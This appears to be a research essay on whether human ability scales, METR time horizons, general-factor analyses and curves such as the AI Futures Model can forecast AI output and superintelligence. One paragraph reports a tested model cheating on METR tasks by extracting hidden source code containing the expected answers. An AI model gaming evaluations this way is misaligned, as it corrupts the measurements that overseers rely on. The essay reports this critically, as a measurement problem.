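Suppose that α is 3, β is 0.5 and length is in minutes. For a 16-minute task, the log-odds of success are 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, a 73% chance. They are 0 (50%) for a 64-minute task and −1 (27%) for a 256-minute task, so this model's 50% time horizon is 64 minutes. The calculation doesn't include how long the AI itself takes.

The result depends on which people METR times. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outside engineers at the same tasks from METR's code. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less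 than 10% in every variation. The data are therefore better evidence of how fast horizons grow than of where a model stands relative to a person, and the argument from human ability depends on the latter.

Long tasks also make measurement harder. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, METR (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models completed almost everything in it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements with these tasks are unreliable beyond 16 hours.

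In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considers none of these a robust measurement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot. At that pace, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals about a year and a half of progress.

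METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes abilities that are growing fast and getting harder to measure. It adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America, and models did worse where the work called for judgement. Longer tasks also make human baselines harder to establish, since few organisations will pay several engineers to spend months on the same problem just to time them.

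Equal steps in task length aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian found that for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, length has almost no bearing on how hard a task is for an AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

The choice of unit can change the shape of the ability-output curve. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, as Lewis observes, that single update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. Measured in doublings, it was an advance of about 1.3, one more step in a long series. If a model's output doubles whenever its horizon doubles, output is a straight line when plotted against minutes but convex when plotted against doublings. A claim that output rises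 ever more steeply with ability therefore means little unless it specifies the unit of ability.

Lewis prefers doublings because the time a person needs seems to multiply, rather than add up, as a task gets harder for them. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions find the same pattern, with less able people taking some constant multiple of the time that abler people need. This is a good reason to think doublings are closer to what people mean by ability, but it doesn't show that one doubling equals any particular number of human SDs.

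### What a test score stands for

A shared unit is useful for forecasting output only if the score predicts output for machines as it does for people. Even for people the prediction is modest. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) puts the correlation between tests of general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens, 2022) argues that earlier work corrected too strongly for range restriction, and lowers the estimate to 0.31. With 0.31 in place of the first section's illustrative 0.5, one SD of ability in a complex job would add about 15% of average output instead of 24%.

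The tests can predict performance on other tasks because people's abilities are correlated. Employers don't need staff to complete patterns of shapes, but people who do that well also tend to learn procedures quickly and notice their own mistakes, so the score is evidence of abilities that the test doesn't measure.

Suppose a job draws equally on two abilities, solving short problems and keeping track of a project over months, and a test measures only the first. If the two correlate at 0.6 among people, a person three SDs above average on the test will typically be 1.8 above average at keeping track of projects, for an average of 2.4 across the two abilities. An AI system with the same test score might be two SDs below the average person at keeping track of projects, for an average of 0.5. A forecast based on the human correlation would still put the AI at 2.4, which is far too high, even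 though the test measured the same ability equally well in both.

Training for a test can make a person's score less informative about their wider abilities. We can infer something about an ordinary person's wider abilities from a digit-span score, but very little about a memory athlete's. Language models are more like the athlete, since their training text may include the test questions and developers often train them on tasks much like those in the benchmarks.

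AI systems have a common factor of their own. The research organisation Epoch AI combines about 50 benchmarks into a single index, and models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as people do on IQ subtests. Lewis argues that each factor works because the members of its group are built alike. If models took IQ tests or people took the AI benchmarks, he expects some signal would remain but be much weaker. The index's scale is as arbitrary as that of IQ. GPT-5 first scored 2.7, then 150 after Epoch changed the scale.

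Personality questionnaires offer direct evidence that a test can mean something different when a machine takes it. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Dorner, Samadi and colleagues found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Their answers also failed to separate into the five factors that psychologists find in people. The models are now old, and personality isn't ability, but researchers need to make the same kind of check before they use any human test on a machine. They need to confirm that the test's parts still correlate in the way that made its score informative.

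Comparing test results with real work is the most useful check. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Those rates imply a 50% horizon of under four hours, while METR's lowest estimate for a model that OpenAI had released by June is 11.3 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such figures as proof that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can score.

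He is probably right about tidy tasks, but the comparison has other problems. OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand to agents as the models improved. The two sets of hours may also be for different kinds of workers. OpenAI's are for someone who knows the company's code, while METR's may be for outsiders. METR's engineers were about ten times faster than outsiders on code they knew. If a similar factor applied at OpenAI, a task that takes an insider three hours would take an outsider about thirty, and the two results would hardly conflict.

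## Whether a single score can stand for an AI's uneven skills

The argument's second premise is that one score describes an AI system. A single score is fairly informative for people because their abilities tend to rise together, but an AI system's abilities may not.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. He proposed that a single hidden variable, called general intelligence, g or the general factor, influences all the scores. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, which uses data from a large British health study, four tests correlated with one another at 0.30 to 0.41. The general factor accounted for 40% of the variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and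 Intelligence*, it typically accounts for 40–60%.

A single score is useful even if the general factor accounts for only 40% of the variance on every test. In that case, a person three SDs above average on the factor will be expected to score 3 × √0.4, or about 1.9 SDs above the mean, on a typical test. Their results on individual tests will scatter around that figure with an SD of about 0.77. On any one test, including tests they have never seen, they have less than a 1% chance of doing worse than the average person.

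The choice of tests also matters little. When a large group of people takes two different, varied sets of tests, the general factors from the two sets correlate highly and rank people in much the same order, according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*.

Nobody has established why people's scores on different tests correlate. People may differ in one mental capacity that every test draws on. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes an alternative, the sampling model, in which any two tests use some of the same basic processes and this overlap alone makes the scores correlate. Under either explanation, many causes of human differences, such as genes, nutrition and schooling, can affect several abilities at once.

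The general factor describes how people in a population differ from each other. According to *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, almost all the evidence for it comes from comparing people, and even one person's performance varies from day to day in a different pattern. A tailor who knows a man's height can guess the length of his arms because the two vary together among men, but the same rule would make a chimpanzee's sleeves much too short. An AI system is also outside the population in which the general factor was found. It had no childhood that improved all its abilities together, and its developer can spend months training it to write programs while neglecting other skills.

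Even among people, a single score may be less informative near the top of the ability range. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study that split 10,535 Irish schoolchildren by their verbal reasoning scores. A single component accounted for 43.6% of the variance in seven other tests among the low scorers, but 36.2% among the high scorers. The effect is not strong, according to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, and only a little more than half of the studies in one meta-analysis directly confirmed it. If the effect is real, anyone extending the curve past the best people starts from the region where a single score is least informative.

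### A common factor among AI models

Researchers have run the same analysis on AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, examined 591 language models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. Later studies found larger shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75% across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% across 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found the largest share, 90%, but across only 19 models and five benchmarks.

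Taken at face value, these figures suggest that AI models are more uniform in their abilities than people are. But Krakauer gives several reasons why a set of models isn't like a sample of people. Each new model is an attempt to improve on earlier ones, so newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers know the benchmarks and train their models to do well on them.

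Release dates account for only part of the pattern. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the common factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. When Zhu made a similar adjustment, the first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% by about 15 percentage points. Zhu notes that removing the trend also removes real progress.

There are also signs of more than one factor. Krakauer found that the common factor's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% after models that reason at length arrived in late 2024, but the later period contained only four models. Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than one with the best-fitting methods, but one factor did better with another family of methods. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second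 pattern, in which models are strong at tasks that require acting on a computer but weak at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on this pattern.

A strong common factor means that one number ranks models well against each other. It doesn't show how they compare with people. Suppose three models have these scores, measured in SDs from the average person:

| Model | Exam questions | Running a long project |
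|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −4 |
| B | +3 | −3 |
| C | +5 | −2 |

Skill at exam questions and skill at running a project correlate perfectly across the models, so a single factor accounts for all the variance. Yet every model beats the average person at exam questions and does far worse at running a project, and the gap grows from five SDs to seven as the models improve. A factor analysis can't detect this. Krakauer and Zhu both first rescaled each benchmark around the average model, which removes any information about how the models compare with people.

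A forecaster could still put the common factor on the horizontal axis and plot how much each model produces. That would be a new curve, fitted to AI systems without any data on people.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against ranking people and AI systems on a single line. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by the goals a system can achieve in different environments, but they see no correct way to list all the possible goals and environments and weight them. Equally reasonable formulas for combining a system's results can give very different scores. For example, model C in the table is 1.5 SDs above the average person if both skills count equally, but 0.6 SDs below if running a project counts for 80%.

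Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman ability at some tasks with mistakes that few people would make. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a picture by altering it in ways that no person would notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues in which the programs were responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, which counts against some critics' conclusion that such programs understand nothing. They argue that a bizarre failure at one task and an excellent IQ score are both weak evidence about whether a system has broad ability.

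The paper is less convincing about people. It relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human skills are largely separate, which is hard to reconcile with the general factor. But its argument about AI doesn't need that view. The objection to arbitrary weights is also somewhat weaker for forecasts about a particular job, because the job determines how much each skill counts. The forecaster then needs to know how good the system is at each skill, and one overall score doesn't contain that information.

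Measurements of AI at work show that its skills are uneven. In a 2023 field experiment that popularised the phrase "jagged frontier", Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI help improved knowledge workers' performance on some kinds of task and worsened it on others. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other kinds of unevenness, including cases where larger models do worse on a benchmark or extra reasoning steps make answers less accurate.

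*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, collects more recent results. On GDPval, a benchmark of work products from 44 occupations, leading models matched or beat experienced professionals on 48–71% of the products. Commercial legal tools were 80% accurate at research, compared with 71% for practising lawyers, but trailed the lawyers by nine percentage points on tasks requiring judgement about context. On another set of professional tests, models scored 67% on one-step tasks and 24% on workflows with many steps. In research engineering, models scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high on projects of 32 to 48 hours.

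Models have improved quickly since the earlier tests, so these levels are probably out of date. The gap between short and long tasks is the more useful finding, because it appears in several fields and most jobs need both kinds of task.

### Weak links

How much a weak skill matters depends on whether a strong one can make up for it. In weak-link production, the poorest of several necessary inputs holds back the whole. Imas and colleagues illustrate this with a firm that needs both coding and writing. They measure a worker's competence, meaning output per worker before any effect of firm size, by the harmonic mean of the two skills:

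competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A worker with a coding skill of 9 and a writing skill of 1 has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. Raising the coding skill tenfold, to 90, gives 2 / (1/90 + 1) = 1.98, a gain of only 10%. No amount of coding skill could bring this worker above 2. Raising the writing skill from 1 to 2 while coding stays at 9 would give 3.3.

Imas and colleagues chose the harmonic mean for their example and did not estimate it from data. Their general model has a setting for how easily one skill can replace another, and it makes a large difference:

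| Rule for combining the skills | Skills 9 and 1 | Skills 90 and 1 | Skills 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 5 | 45.5 | 5 |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 3 | 9.5 | 5 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 1.98 | 5 |
| Weakest skill only | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Data on people seldom distinguish these rules, because people's skills tend to rise together. Workers with skills of 2 and 2 have a competence of 2 under every rule, and workers with 4 and 4 have a competence of 4. A study that tested only coding could therefore find that output rose with coding skill, even though output depended equally on writing. An AI system with skills of 90 in coding and 1 in writing would score 90 in that study, but its competence could be anywhere from 1 to 45.5, depending on the rule.

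In software development, a large gain in one skill may raise output much less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. Suppose AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else. Releases would then rise by 30% if coding were about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest might include deciding what to build, reviewing code and fixing faults. On the same assumptions, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%.

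The result fits a weak-link account, but other explanations are possible. The 180% is the largest increase in activity, so it may not describe the same developers as the 30%. Some of the extra activity may also have been code of little value, in which case useful coding rose by less than 180%.

### Why a team can beat a more able machine

People make up for each other's weak skills by working together. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a team's level in each skill is the average of its members' levels. A coder with skills of 9 and 1 and a writer with skills of 1 and 9 each have a competence of 1.8 alone. As a team, they average 5 in both skills and have a competence of 5, though neither has learned anything new.

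A team of three coders and one writer would average 7 in coding and 3 in writing. The averages that some mix of people can reach form the convex hull of their individual profiles. With only coders and writers, it is the straight line from (9, 1) to (1, 9). Imas and colleagues also add a dimension for coordination, a skill that determines how well a firm works as it grows.

An AI system with skills of 4 and 4 has a competence of 4, more than twice that of any individual coder or writer. A coder and a writer working together still do better, with a competence of 5. Running more copies of a system doesn't help with its weak spots, because the copies share them. For example, averaging two copies that each have skills of 90 and 1 still gives 90 and 1.

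Imas and colleagues call an AI superintelligent if it dominates the whole human hull. In this example it would need more than 9 in both coding and writing, because the hull includes every specialist working alone. This is stricter than requiring it to beat human teams. A system with skills of 6 and 6 would beat every human team in competence, although coders would still code better. But the strict definition avoids the problem of arbitrary weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise, because a system above the whole hull beats any human team of the same size under every rule in the table.

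The human team produces more per worker, but the AI system can produce more for the same money if its copies are cheap enough. If the AI system's competence is 4 and the human team's is 5, this happens once a copy costs less than 80% of a person's wage, ignoring the effects of team size. Different AI models may also fill each other's gaps, as coders and writers do, and *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* proposes combining models for this purpose.

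A person can also supply the skill that a machine lacks. If the system with skills of 90 and 1 works with a human writer, their skills average 45.5 and 5, which gives the pair a competence of 9. The tenfold gain in coding that raised a lone worker's competence by 10% raises this team's by 80%.

### If the last weak spot closes

A possible reply is that a broad AI system may not stay weak at anything for long, and that output could jump when its last weak spot disappears. Suppose a job needs ten skills, and a system scores 9 on nine of them and 1 on the other. If competence is the harmonic mean of these scores, it is 5. Raising the nine strong skills tenfold, to 90, raises competence only to 9.1. Raising the last skill to 90 as well then raises competence to 90. Someone who watched output during the first stage would have had little reason to expect the jump in the second.

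This is a good reason not to assume that effects will stay modest because they have been modest so far. But the rise would be sudden only if the last weak skill improved suddenly. If that skill went from 1 to 2, competence would go from 9.1 to 16.7, and if it reached 10, competence would be 50. Output would climb steeply while the skill improved. If output is instead limited by something physical, such as the time a cell culture takes to grow, improving the system's cognitive skills won't remove that limit.

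Whether weak spots close by themselves depends on why models improve at many things together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. One underlying ability may govern performance on very different tasks, so that raising it improves them all. Or the abilities may be separate, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay for the work. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Anthropic concentrated on coding and its Claude models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI takes as slight evidence for separate abilities. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. It still expects broad improvement to continue as long as the investment does, so weak spots could close even if developers have to pay to close each one.

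Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI systems are built differently from brains. Those advantages could leave most work unaffected, because a system's weakest skill can still be better than any person's. A system with a coding skill of 90 and a writing skill of 10 would exceed the best coder and the best writer in the example, and its competence would be 18. A forecaster who placed it on a human curve by its coding skill would expect 90, and one who used the average of its skills would expect 50.

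## Whether the curve keeps its shape beyond the best people

The third premise of the argument is that the ability-output curve keeps its shape past the most able person. The invented curves in the first section were close together within the human range but far apart beyond it, so data on people were not enough to tell which was right.

### Curves that agree inside the range

Forecasters face a similar problem when they extend trends over time. People who doubt AI forecasts often reply that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, S-shaped curves that start out exponential and then flatten. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* concedes that this is technically true, because every growing process eventually reaches a physical or practical limit. Its example is the total number of cases in an epidemic.

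A doctor who knows that an epidemic will level off still doesn't know when, though. Suppose a disease whose cases at first double every week infects one person in a town of 10,000 and one in a city of a million, and both epidemics follow a logistic curve, a common formula for a sigmoid. After five weeks each place has had about 32 cases. After 20 weeks the town has had about 9,900 and the city about 512,000. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the first five weeks of cases, because population size hardly affects those early numbers.

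The same thing happens when ability replaces time on the horizontal axis. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts how quickly AI systems will take over the work of improving AI, and how quickly they will improve after that. Part of it is an ability-output curve for research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. The median researcher at an AI company has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs higher, has a taste of 3.7, meaning that each experiment they choose is worth 3.7 times as much. Taste rises exponentially with SDs, both between these two points and beyond them, until it nears a limit:

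taste = 3.7^(SDs above the median ÷ 3.1)

So each SD multiplies taste by about 1.5. One gap is the 3.1 SDs between the two researchers. A straight line through the same two points adds 2.7 to taste for every gap. A logistic curve can also pass through both points and then level off at a ceiling, and the ceiling of 10 in this table is arbitrary.

| Distance above the median researcher | Exponential | Straight line | Logistic, ceiling of 10 |
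|---|---|---|---|
| Half a gap (1.55 SDs) | 1.92 | 2.35 | 2.03 |
| One gap (3.1 SDs) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Two gaps (6.2 SDs) | 13.7 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Three gaps (9.3 SDs) | 50.7 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| Six gaps (18.6 SDs) | 2,566 | 17.2 | 10.0 |

At half a gap the highest value is 22% above the lowest. At three gaps it is 5.6 times the lowest.

More data from people would be a slow way to distinguish the exponential from the logistic curve, since the two differ by about 6% at half a gap. If a survey asked researchers to estimate taste at that level, and a typical answer was wrong by a factor of two, it would need about 600 respondents for the difference between the curves to be twice the standard error of the average answer.

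Even a measurement at three gaps might not be enough to choose between the straight line and the logistic curve, because they are almost equal there. Beyond that point the line keeps rising, while the logistic curve has nearly reached its ceiling. A forecaster who knew that taste was about 9 at three gaps would still not know whether it would be 10 or 17 at six gaps.

### How the AI Futures Model uses the curve

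The developers calculate research effort by multiplying taste by experiment throughput, the rate at which a project gets experiments done. Throughput depends on coding labour and computing power, and both have diminishing returns. For example, having four times as many coders work in parallel has only the same effect as making the original coders work twice as fast. Research effort rises in direct proportion to taste, however. At three gaps, the exponential curve therefore gives 5.6 times as much research effort as the straight line, and a project with the same software and equipment would improve its software 5.6 times as fast.

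Under the model's definition, superintelligence lies at a level of ability where the curves disagree. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. This puts the AI three times as far above the median as the best researcher is, at 9.3 SDs. Artificial superintelligence must have the same kind of lead over the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

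Here SDs measure rank. Because the number of real people is limited, AI Futures Project imagines an unlimited number of researchers from parallel Earths and finds the AI's percentile among them. But nobody could check what a researcher at 9.3 SDs would produce.

The definition uses rank, so a machine could meet it whichever curve is right. Its taste would be 14 times that of the best human researcher if the curve is exponential, but only 2.5 times if it is a straight line.

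The shape also affects whether AI progress can speed itself up. In the model, software efficiency is the amount by which better methods stretch a given amount of computing power. If S is software efficiency, it grows at this rate:

growth rate of S = research effort ÷ S^β

The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Effective compute is S multiplied by the computing power used for training, and each doubling of it moves an AI up the taste scale by a fixed number of SDs. AI Futures Project estimated that number from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various measures.

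Suppose AI does all the research while computing power and coding stay fixed. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, research effort is proportional to S^m, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β). When m is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, which AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. In its median case, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so progress driven by taste alone slows down, and each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of its simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

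Those 38% depend on the exponential curve, because only an exponential keeps m constant as taste rises. At the median figures, one doubling of effective compute moves an AI up by about 0.41 SDs. Each doubling raises taste by the same percentage on the exponential, but on the straight line it adds the same amount, about 0.35, which is a smaller percentage each time. On the straight line, m is therefore down to about 0.14 when the AI matches the best researcher, and to 0.06 at three gaps. Even if AI systems moved up the scale twice as fast as the median, m on the straight line would drop below β before they caught up with the best person, whereas on the exponential it would stay at about 0.5 and progress would accelerate.

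Superintelligence could still arrive if the curve were a straight line, because projects will also get more computing power. The model includes this, and its median case reaches superintelligence without a taste-only singularity. But the shape of the curve could determine whether getting there takes months or many years.

### The survey behind the curve

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, discussed the model with its developers and wrote in a summary on the forum LessWrong that he had no idea whether someone nine SDs above the median would find research ideas 50 times better. One of the developers replied that an exponential is a good approximation around the human range, but that the model's curve is less steep in practice because the model also includes limits on taste.

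The limits are probably far above the best person in most of the simulations. AI Futures Project left them out of its calculation of when doublings get faster, explaining that they usually delay superintelligence only somewhat. A ceiling of 10 would delay it greatly, so the model must usually put its limits much higher. Kwa's objection concerns the region between the best person and those limits, and the developer's reply mainly defends the curve below that region.

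For the human range, the developer cited a survey with 12 respondents and warned Kwa to treat it with great caution. It compared the rise in taste per SD between the 90th percentile and the top researchers with the rise per SD between the median and the top. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if they are the best of 100. These are presumably proportional rises, since equal absolute rises would mean a straight line.

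We can work out what ratio each curve would produce if the top researcher is 3.1 SDs above the median:

| Curve | Ratio the survey should find | Taste at three gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.00 | 50.7 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100 | 0.99 | 35.7 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 10 | 0.93 | 9.4 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 5 | 0.78 | 5.0 |
| Straight line | 0.73 | 9.1 |

The survey therefore gives some reason to doubt both the straight line and a ceiling just above the best researchers. It barely helps in choosing between a ceiling of 10, a ceiling of 100 and no ceiling at all, the choice that matters most for forecasting superintelligence. The answers are also opinions about research taste, not measurements of how people's experiments turned out.

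Kwa also doubted that a company's taste is the average of its members' taste, as the model assumes. Under that assumption, replacing one of 1,000 median researchers with someone whose taste is 3.7 raises the company's taste by about 0.3%. But the best researchers often choose directions for everyone else, and if one median researcher chose every experiment, replacing that person with the better researcher could raise it by 270%. The developers had planned to replace the average with something better but ran out of time. If leaders matter this much, the observed success of companies with outstanding researchers could reflect those researchers' position as well as their ability, and an AI would gain the same advantage only if people let it lead.

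### Reasons to extend the curve

Extending the curve is a good guess for systems slightly better than the best person, and a forecaster who refuses to do so needs some other basis for an estimate. At 1.1 gaps, or about 3.4 SDs, the exponential gives a taste of 4.2, the logistic curve with a ceiling of 10 gives 4.1 and the straight line gives 4.0. Any of these figures would be far wrong only if output changed abruptly at the level of the best living researcher. That would be odd, because how research works doesn't depend on who happens to be alive. The figures become unreliable gradually, and by two gaps the highest is more than twice the lowest.

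The lack of flattening within the human range is also only weak evidence against a nearby ceiling, because a logistic curve looks exponential until it gets fairly close to its ceiling. Suppose the ceiling on taste could lie anywhere between 3.7 and 1,000, with each doubling in that span equally likely to contain it. If the survey could rule out every ceiling below 5, it would eliminate only about 5% of the probability. Whether a ceiling exists depends on the kind of work, so the shape of the human curve can't replace knowledge of the task.

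Other forecasters extend human differences in much the same way. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates r, the returns to research on AI software. When r is above 1, software progress accelerates after AI takes over the research. The paper's median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, after adjustments for limited computing power and for AI becoming smarter over time. Under a formula that AI Futures Project uses to interpret r in its earlier work, 2^(1/r − 1), each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last at the median, 0.61 times as long at the top of the range and 2.8 times as long at the bottom. The evidence is therefore consistent with anything from rapid acceleration to progress that quickly slows.

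One way to adjust for smarter AI is to convert ability into numbers of researchers. Suppose a researcher one SD more able is worth three ordinary researchers working in parallel, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. A forecaster can then assume that each further SD also multiplies the pace by 1.5. One forecaster who uses this method admitted that it makes two unrealistic assumptions, which he hopes roughly cancel. The first is that extra parallel workers can substitute for greater ability, although perhaps no number of average people could do what one genius does. The second is that extra workers help without limit, although in reality they would run out of useful things to do. The method works if gains in ability themselves keep helping without limit, which is the third premise again.

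The starting slope is uncertain too. The same forecaster's usual parameters implied that ten times the effective compute would make researchers progress 4 times as fast. He got 2.2 when he recalculated the figure from a survey of researchers at AI companies and another writer's estimate of the compute needed to get from a weaker to a stronger human expert. A commenter pointed out that one input depended on whether the comparison was with a company made up entirely of median researchers or with a real company. Over four tenfold increases in compute, a factor of 4 compounds to 256 and a factor of 2.2 to about 23, so two forecasters who agree on an exponential can still differ by more than a factor of ten.

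Another reason to expect a steep curve is that a mind ahead of all others reaches new ideas first. Other scientists have already had most of the ideas an ordinary scientist could have. A system more able than anyone before it may find many ideas that are easy for it but were nearly impossible for everyone else. On this argument, returns to ability should be larger above the human range than within it. The forecaster who recalculated the slope found this plausible and suggested testing it by comparing the best person in a field with the tenth-best instead of the median, since the advantage of reaching ideas first should grow as one gets closer to the single best person.

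A simple example shows why this might happen. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 100 ideas at each level of difficulty. Researchers can find only ideas at or below their own level, and everyone who can find an idea is equally likely to find it first. There are 900 researchers at level 1, 90 at level 2, nine at level 3 and one at level 4. All 1,000 compete for the ideas at level 1, but only 100 can find those at level 2, ten can find those at level 3, and one can find those at level 4.

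| Researcher | Expected number of ideas |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.1 |
| Level 2 | 1.1 |
| Level 3 | 11.1 |
| Level 4 | 111.1 |

Among people, each level of ability multiplies output by about ten, even though every level contains the same number of ideas. This happens because each step up leaves fewer competitors. A machine at level 5 would find 160 ideas: 100 at level 5, half of the 100 at level 4, and about ten from the levels below. Extending the human pattern would instead predict about 1,100. A machine at level 6 would find 260. Above the best people there are no competitors, so each further level adds only 100 ideas and the curve becomes a straight line.

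So the argument explains why output might rise steeply near the top, but it isn't a good reason to expect the same steepness further out. The conclusion would change if harder ideas were also more numerous or more valuable, but the example assumes they are neither. The argument also applies less to the whole field than to the individual. If the level 3 researchers stopped work, the best researcher would find the 90 ideas they had been taking, and the field's total would stay the same. Only ideas that nobody else could have found add to the field's total, and a discovery that others would have made a month later adds little.

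### Measuring research taste

Forecasts that depend on taste would be easier to trust if someone could measure taste. Researchers have begun to test AI systems' judgement about research, and so far the systems have done badly.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built a benchmark for AI safety research at Anthropic that tests whether an AI system can pick the research proposal that experienced researchers preferred. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals from questions they had inferred from 93 proposals written by people. The researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

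Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was 53%, barely above chance. Discussing the proposals and keeping only confident judgements raised it to 68%, and requiring a difference of two points between scores raised it to 77%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

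Claude Fable 5, the best AI system in the test, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Almost all the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general tasks done on a computer. This fits the AI Futures Model's decision to track taste separately from coding. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so it is hard to rank the models or say how fast they are improving.

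An earlier group of researchers used citations instead of human opinions. They collected 200 papers from early 2024 about training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and kept the 38 that proposed new training methods for reasoning. They ranked these papers by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months. AI models then compared the papers in pairs, reading a summary of each idea without its results, and picked the more promising one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 predicted the citations about as poorly as weaker models did, whichever of three prompts they received. Longer summaries of the methods didn't help much.

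The group concluded that these models did not have superhuman research taste, but was reluctant to say that their taste was below human level. Citations depend on fashion and on who wrote the paper, and the group did not show that experts could have predicted them either. All 38 papers also had at least 20 citations, so the test left out the bad ideas that a good judge would find easiest to reject. One reader of the AI Futures Model was more generous to AI, citing several earlier studies as signs that even older models roughly matched PhD students at top universities.

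Neither method could recognise taste far above the human level. A judge better than the researchers would sometimes disagree with them and be right. Suppose the researchers' favourite is the better proposal in 80% of the pairs. A perfect judge would then score 80%, while a system that had learned to imitate the researchers could score higher. So a benchmark based on agreement with researchers can show an AI approaching the best people, but it can't show how far beyond them the AI has gone or whether the curve is exponential or straight. Measuring that would require running experiments the AI chose and comparing the results with those of experiments people chose. Citations would work better in principle, because future readers can value an idea that no present expert recognised, but they take years to accumulate.

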